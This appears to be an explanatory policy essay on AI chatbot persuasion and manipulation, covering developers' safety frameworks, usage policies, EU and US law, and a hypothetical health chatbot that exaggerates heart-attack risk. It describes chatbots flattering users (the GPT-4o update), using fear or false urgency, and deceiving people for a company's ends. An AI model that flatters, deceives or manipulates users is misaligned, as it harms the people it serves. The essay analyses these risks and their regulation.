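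Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day, 3 November, touched on politics. More than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the October share. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* records that election-related use reached only a little over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 US vote, although that figure covers Anthropic's products as a whole.

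Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. These requests deserve attention even though they are few, because someone choosing a county judge may have no source other than the chatbot, while a voter who has followed a Senate race for months can compare its answer with what they have already heard.

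How researchers define politics also affects the figures. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used Anthropic's data from April and May and counted about half a percent of US conversations as political, less than a tenth of Anthropic's October figure. The difference is largely because the paper counted only conversations whose main subject was politics or public records, while the October figure included any that touched on a political or social issue. Only 3% of the conversations the paper counted as political ended in advice or a recommendation.

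### What observation cannot show

Free Systems also used the data to test whether primary elections cause more political conversations with chatbots. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and 22 others held theirs later. Political conversations rose by about 20% in the first group relative to the second, while related subjects such as personal finance showed no similar rise. The election calendar served as a substitute for random assignment, because chatbot users didn't choose when their state would vote.

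That comparison shows that elections lead people to ask about politics, but not that the answers change anyone's vote. Measuring that would require comparing similar voters who received different answers, or none. Without such a comparison, researchers have only correlations. For example, in a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, researchers at the University of Oxford found that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. The warmth may have cheered people up, or Claude may have replied more warmly to people who were already cheerful.

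Some harms don't show up in a conversation, because a user who acts on false advice may never mention it again. Rare harms are also easy to miss before release. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, an A/B test with 10,000 people would have only about a one in ten chance of including even one case. The same update would harm 5,000 of 500 million users, but the company would learn of them only if they complained or a journalist or doctor linked the harm to the system.

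Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and a company whose tests reveal a problem before anyone else notices usually has no reason to mention it. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode in unusual detail, but its account left out how many people took part in the A/B test and how much more they liked the flattering version. xAI has not published enough evidence for anyone to check its story about the employee.

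In Anthropic's pilot, three outside research groups, from Stanford University, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Each group chose its own questions and was free to publish results that embarrassed the company. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic did not let the researchers read any conversations. Instead, Claude answered their questions about each conversation, and they saw only the resulting categories and percentages.

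This arrangement makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody can open the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has put them in the wrong category. The researchers practised on a public collection of chats in which people used AI more casually, so some questions that had worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic also removed or altered some categories that described how people had evaded its safeguards, and told the researchers when it did so.

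A researcher studying whether Claude manipulates people would face all of these difficulties at once, because Claude would be judging its own conversations. If some users agreed to let researchers read their conversations, the researchers could check a sample of Claude's judgements. They could also ask those users a month later what they had done with the advice, although the people whom a chatbot has hurt most may be the least willing to take part.

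## What companies and laws require before and after release

Written rules on what a company must test before release and what it owes users afterwards would make outsiders less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they check a model for, and usage policies, which list what customers may not do with it. The European Union and several American states have also passed laws. Many of these rules now mention manipulation, but the testing rules mainly address disasters, and the rules on everyday deception include little about testing.

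### OpenAI's persuasion threshold

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four dangers that it would measure in its most advanced models. The others were cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models acting on their own. It graded persuasion by comparing the model with human persuaders, and the grade after safeguards limited what the company could do next:

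| Grade | How persuasive the model's content could be | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release the model |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release the model |
| High | Like someone who changes opinion across a whole country | Keep developing it, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Not develop it further |

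OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. If it hadn't, the scale would have been hard to apply by 2026. Chatbots had beaten champion debaters in text conversations, which is clearly better than the ordinary person in the "medium" row. But persuading paid volunteers one at a time is different from changing opinion across a country, and eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income had barely changed anyone's mind.

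OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible on that scale without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which one it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and gave its work on standards for tracing the origin of content as an example.

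The experts quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake given that models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with manipulation, because it is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack and hard to test for before release.

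*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion. But it argues that society could hardly prepare for a model at the old "critical" grade, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, so the developer should look for early signs of one. This is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion, even for someone who doubts that such a model is possible, because only tests would show whether models were getting closer to that level.

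The tests are imperfect, as the unnamed researcher said, but Google DeepMind's experiments have since shown that a company can measure manipulation in a laboratory, at least with small stand-ins for harm. OpenAI's definition of severity is a bigger obstacle because manipulation often does a little damage to each of many people. A chatbot that talked 10,000 customers into a backup plan they didn't need would fall far below the threshold.

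The change also left a gap, because usage rules bind customers and don't require OpenAI to measure anything in its own models. Nine days after dropping persuasion from its framework, the company began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it had no test for flattery. The old framework probably wouldn't have caught the problem either, since it graded how well a model could change people's minds, not how readily it agreed with them.

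### Manipulation in newer safety frameworks

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the current version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that people could reasonably expect severe harm on a large scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a lot.

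Test results feed into the release decision in four steps:

1. Before the first release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning" tests. Google told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that its new tests for manipulation include human participants.
2. If the model reaches an alert level, which the company sets so that it gets a warning before the model crosses the real threshold, experts from inside and outside the company examine how close it is.
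3. The company writes a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards, but if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the threshold still distant, it can raise the alert level instead.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to agree before release.

The threshold covers misuse by people who want to cause harm, not manipulation by Google's own chatbot during ordinary use. Google DeepMind (2026) says its studies measure both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it, but the threshold depends only on what a model can do. A model could use fear or false urgency in a third of its replies and stay below the threshold if those tactics rarely worked. The framework therefore covers some very large outcome harms and leaves process harms to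 the company's other policies.

Later versions of a model need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the earlier justification for release. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people might not qualify, because it changed the model's manner more than its abilities. Google can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those limited to a few trusted testers. This exception is sensible if the model is honest, but testers would be the first people exposed to a manipulative model, so they should at least know what they are testing.

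The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest update overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google's published assessments partly answer this objection. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treated harmful manipulation as one of four areas of risk. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave harmful manipulation a chapter, with possible routes to harm, an assessment against the threshold and a section on independent outside testing. The report's part on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but no separate section on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses manipulation.

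OpenAI had decided to drop manipulation from its rules, but new legal requirements seem to have brought it back in May 2026, in a second document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how the company meets the new requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

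Manipulation returned to OpenAI's document with much less detail than the other risks. The document describes three levels of ability for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and believes monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing before release.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations. A laboratory test can't show that someone is running a thousand fake accounts, but a company that monitors its service may notice them. The argument doesn't work for manipulation by the chatbot itself, because with monitoring alone, customers would be the first to encounter it. Any developer could check its model's replies for manipulative tactics before release, using a method like Google DeepMind's.

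### What usage policies forbid

Usage policies are much stricter about ordinary deception than frameworks are. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. They set no minimum amount of harm, so a retailer that used an OpenAI model to give even one customer a false midnight deadline would break the rules. The November 2025 version has the same clause, and the latest revision mostly concerned training rival models, protecting children, high-stakes decisions and national security.

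The ban has no general exception for people who have agreed to be deceived. Read literally, it covers both the retailer's false deadline and a study in which volunteers consent to talk to a misleading chatbot. OpenAI can grant exceptions to partners case by case. The policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" while allowing research and model evaluation, but they don't explain the difference. An outside team that tests whether ChatGPT manipulates people could therefore lose its access. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a standing exception for studies that have consent, debriefing and approval from an ethics board.

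OpenAI has a separate rule for political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define as producing or distributing messages on a large scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A chatbot that argues for basic income when no such measure is on the ballot seems to fall outside that definition, though it may still break the general rule against deceiving people if it hides its aim.

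Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts: rules for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products, including chatbots for consumers. The company's Safeguards Team monitors whether customers comply. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarises one clause as a ban on applications that use deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm. On that reading, the clause would apply more clearly to a chatbot designed to distress people than to one that deceives them for their own good.

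Anthropic's high-risk requirements include human oversight and telling people that they are dealing with AI. Its *Usage policy update* says that these requirements apply to legal, financial and employment uses, and only when consumers see the output. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic replaced a blanket ban on political uses with limits on deceptive or disruptive ones. The new policy leaves more room for honest political persuasion than OpenAI's rule does, and fits better with the view that persuasion is wrong only when its method is.

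Usage policies have two weaknesses as a substitute for law. A developer that finds a violation can close the customer's account, but it doesn't have to compensate or even inform the people the customer deceived. And a company hasn't agreed to any usage policy if it runs its own model, or an open model whose licence doesn't restrict how it is used.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI outright. The ban applies to selling, supplying or using a system if all of these conditions hold:

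- The system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, the person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

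A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Both bans apply even if the company meant no harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The third condition is hard to prove for any one person, for the same reason that researchers can't tell which participants bought the backup plan because of the false deadline. A regulator would need something like a controlled comparison, which the company is most likely to have, so an internal A/B test in which sales rose could become evidence against it.

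The fourth condition excludes most everyday manipulation. A customer who buys an unnecessary backup plan has lost some money, but probably not enough to count as significant harm. The EU's older and less famous Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 handles this case much better. It bans sellers from rushing consumers into a decision by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time. Nobody has to show that the customer suffered serious harm or that the seller used AI.

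The AI Act also sets rules for companies that build general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to follow them. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final code, published that July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. This risk covers manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

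The code expects signatories to evaluate their models for each of these risks, which is in some tension with OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it can ask whether a framework without levels for manipulation is good enough.

The Commission also proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and EU lawmakers took them up in 2026. The main proposal for high-risk systems was to postpone many of the duties. The Commission did not propose weakening the ban on manipulation.

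### When a test comes under European law

The AI Act distinguishes testing from release, though not quite at the same point as research ethics does. It excludes systems that people develop and use only for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The second exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment.

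Google DeepMind's experiments with invented supplements and imaginary investments would probably count as simulated. The basic-income assistant is harder to classify, because people used it for their own tasks for months. A university running such a study in Europe could argue that the system existed only for science, but a company testing a future product in the same way could not. Two groups of people could therefore have the same conversations but different legal protection, depending on why someone built the chatbot.

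The Act's consent rules for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems outside official test programmes closely resemble those in research ethics. Before such a test, the company must send a plan to the authorities and get their approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must generally give informed consent beforehand. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

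The last requirement is a poor fit for persuasion, because a company can reverse a chatbot's decision to refuse a loan but can't simply reverse a change in someone's political views. The requirement matters here because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. A live test of a chatbot designed to win votes would therefore normally need consent, while a test of one that sells phone plans would not, because that use isn't on the list.

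### American rules for chatbots

The United States has no general federal law on manipulative AI. State laws mostly require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to respond properly to users in danger:

| Law | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
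| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | May 2025 | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the company may not use what people tell it to target most advertisements at them |
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | The company must remind users that they are not talking to a human, and have a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California's law on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for users known to be minors |
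| California's law on AI in health care | January 2026 | AI may not imply that its advice comes from a licensed health professional |

These laws address lies about who is speaking much more than other lies. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine and then invents a midnight deadline complies with both California chatbot laws. An AI label did not detectably weaken persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

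Utah's limit on advertising addresses the problem more directly, since it stops a company from exploiting what someone has confided. An early version of California's companion chatbot law would also have required companies to act against unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but legislators removed that part. The law that passed doesn't stop a chatbot from hinting that it has more to say whenever someone tries to leave.

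California also requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which is one reason OpenAI wrote its second document. That document gives, as an example of severe harm, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that slightly misled millions of people would not meet that standard, because there would be no single incident.

General consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither definition mentions AI or exempts deception that a business describes as a test.

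In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.ai's owner, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but a regulator can use them to demand information that companies rarely publish, such as whether a product test counted a longer conversation as a success.

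### A health chatbot in a study, a trial and a product

Suppose a fitness company wants inactive adults to exercise more. Its chatbot tells people they have a 30% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, when their actual chance is 3%. Many start walking every day and become healthier. A few become anxious, and one with an undiagnosed heart condition trains too hard and collapses.

In the first stage, a university team tests the message on 1,000 volunteers. The team tells them beforehand that the chatbot may mislead them about health, has them talk to it for 20 minutes, and shows them the correct figure before they leave. If the team has federal money, the Common Rule applies, and an ethics board probably has to approve the plan. The board might ask the team to use an invented disease, or to exclude people who have a heart condition or severe anxiety about their health.

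In Europe, the AI Act would probably exclude this study as scientific research, but data protection law would still apply to anything the volunteers said about their health. The team might also need permission from the company that supplies the model. If the fitness company ran the same study in the United States with its own money, it could usually skip ethics board review and the debriefing, although a few states, such as Maryland, extend the Common Rule to private research.

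In the second stage, the company tests the message on its own customers. The app shows 5,000 of them a risk of 30% and another 5,000 a risk of 3%, then counts how often they exercise. Consumer law now applies in full, because the company is giving half of these customers a false figure.

People may no longer be asked for consent at this stage, even though they are starting to make real decisions. The AI Act no longer excludes the chatbot, but its consent rules for live tests cover only the high-risk uses it lists, which don't include general fitness coaching. If the company claims that the chatbot prevents or treats heart disease, regulators may treat it as a medical device, and testing it on patients could then require both consent and an ethics review. The company can often avoid those duties by describing the same chatbot as a wellness coach.

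In the third stage, everyone who uses the app gets the 30% figure. This table shows the main duties at each stage, assuming that the university has federal funding, the company doesn't, and the chatbot is not a medical device:

| Duty | University study | Trial on customers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get consent to deception | Yes, as a condition of the study | No specific duty, but consumer law forbids misleading them | Same as in the trial |
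| Get independent approval first | Yes, from an ethics board | No | No |
| Obey the EU ban on manipulation | Probably excluded as research | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| Tell people they are talking to AI | The board decides what the team may withhold | In the EU, unless it is obvious; in some US states, for some chatbots | Same as in the trial |
| Correct the false figure afterwards | Yes, through debriefing | Not automatically, though a regulator or court may order it | Same as in the trial |

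The EU ban might not apply even to the finished product. Most users benefit from exercise, so the company would argue that significant harm is unlikely. A regulator could reply that some frightened, unfit people will predictably exercise too hard, and that the Act also covers harm to a minority. Whether the ban applies would depend on evidence about rare injuries, which a trial with 10,000 people might not provide.

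Consumer law is a better tool because it can treat the false figure as misleading without proof that anyone collapsed. The FTC presumes that health claims matter to consumers. In Europe, the company would be at legal risk if the figure was likely to persuade people to buy or renew a subscription. A model supplier's rules, such as OpenAI's, would also forbid the message from the first day, but the company could avoid them by switching to a model with no such terms.

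Now suppose the company corrects the figure to 3% but tells the chatbot to describe a fatal heart attack every evening to users who have mentioned a parent's death. Each statement is true, and the chatbot admits that it is a machine. An ethics board could refuse to approve a study of this message, but the product needs no such approval. American deception law is hard to apply unless the overall impression is misleading, and the rule on unfairness requires substantial injury. The EU might act if it could show that users were likely to suffer serious psychological harm. Otherwise the main barriers are the model supplier's usage policy and, if the company is using the fear to sell something, EU law on aggressive selling. If the chatbot is free and the company built the model itself, there may be no specific rule against the message.
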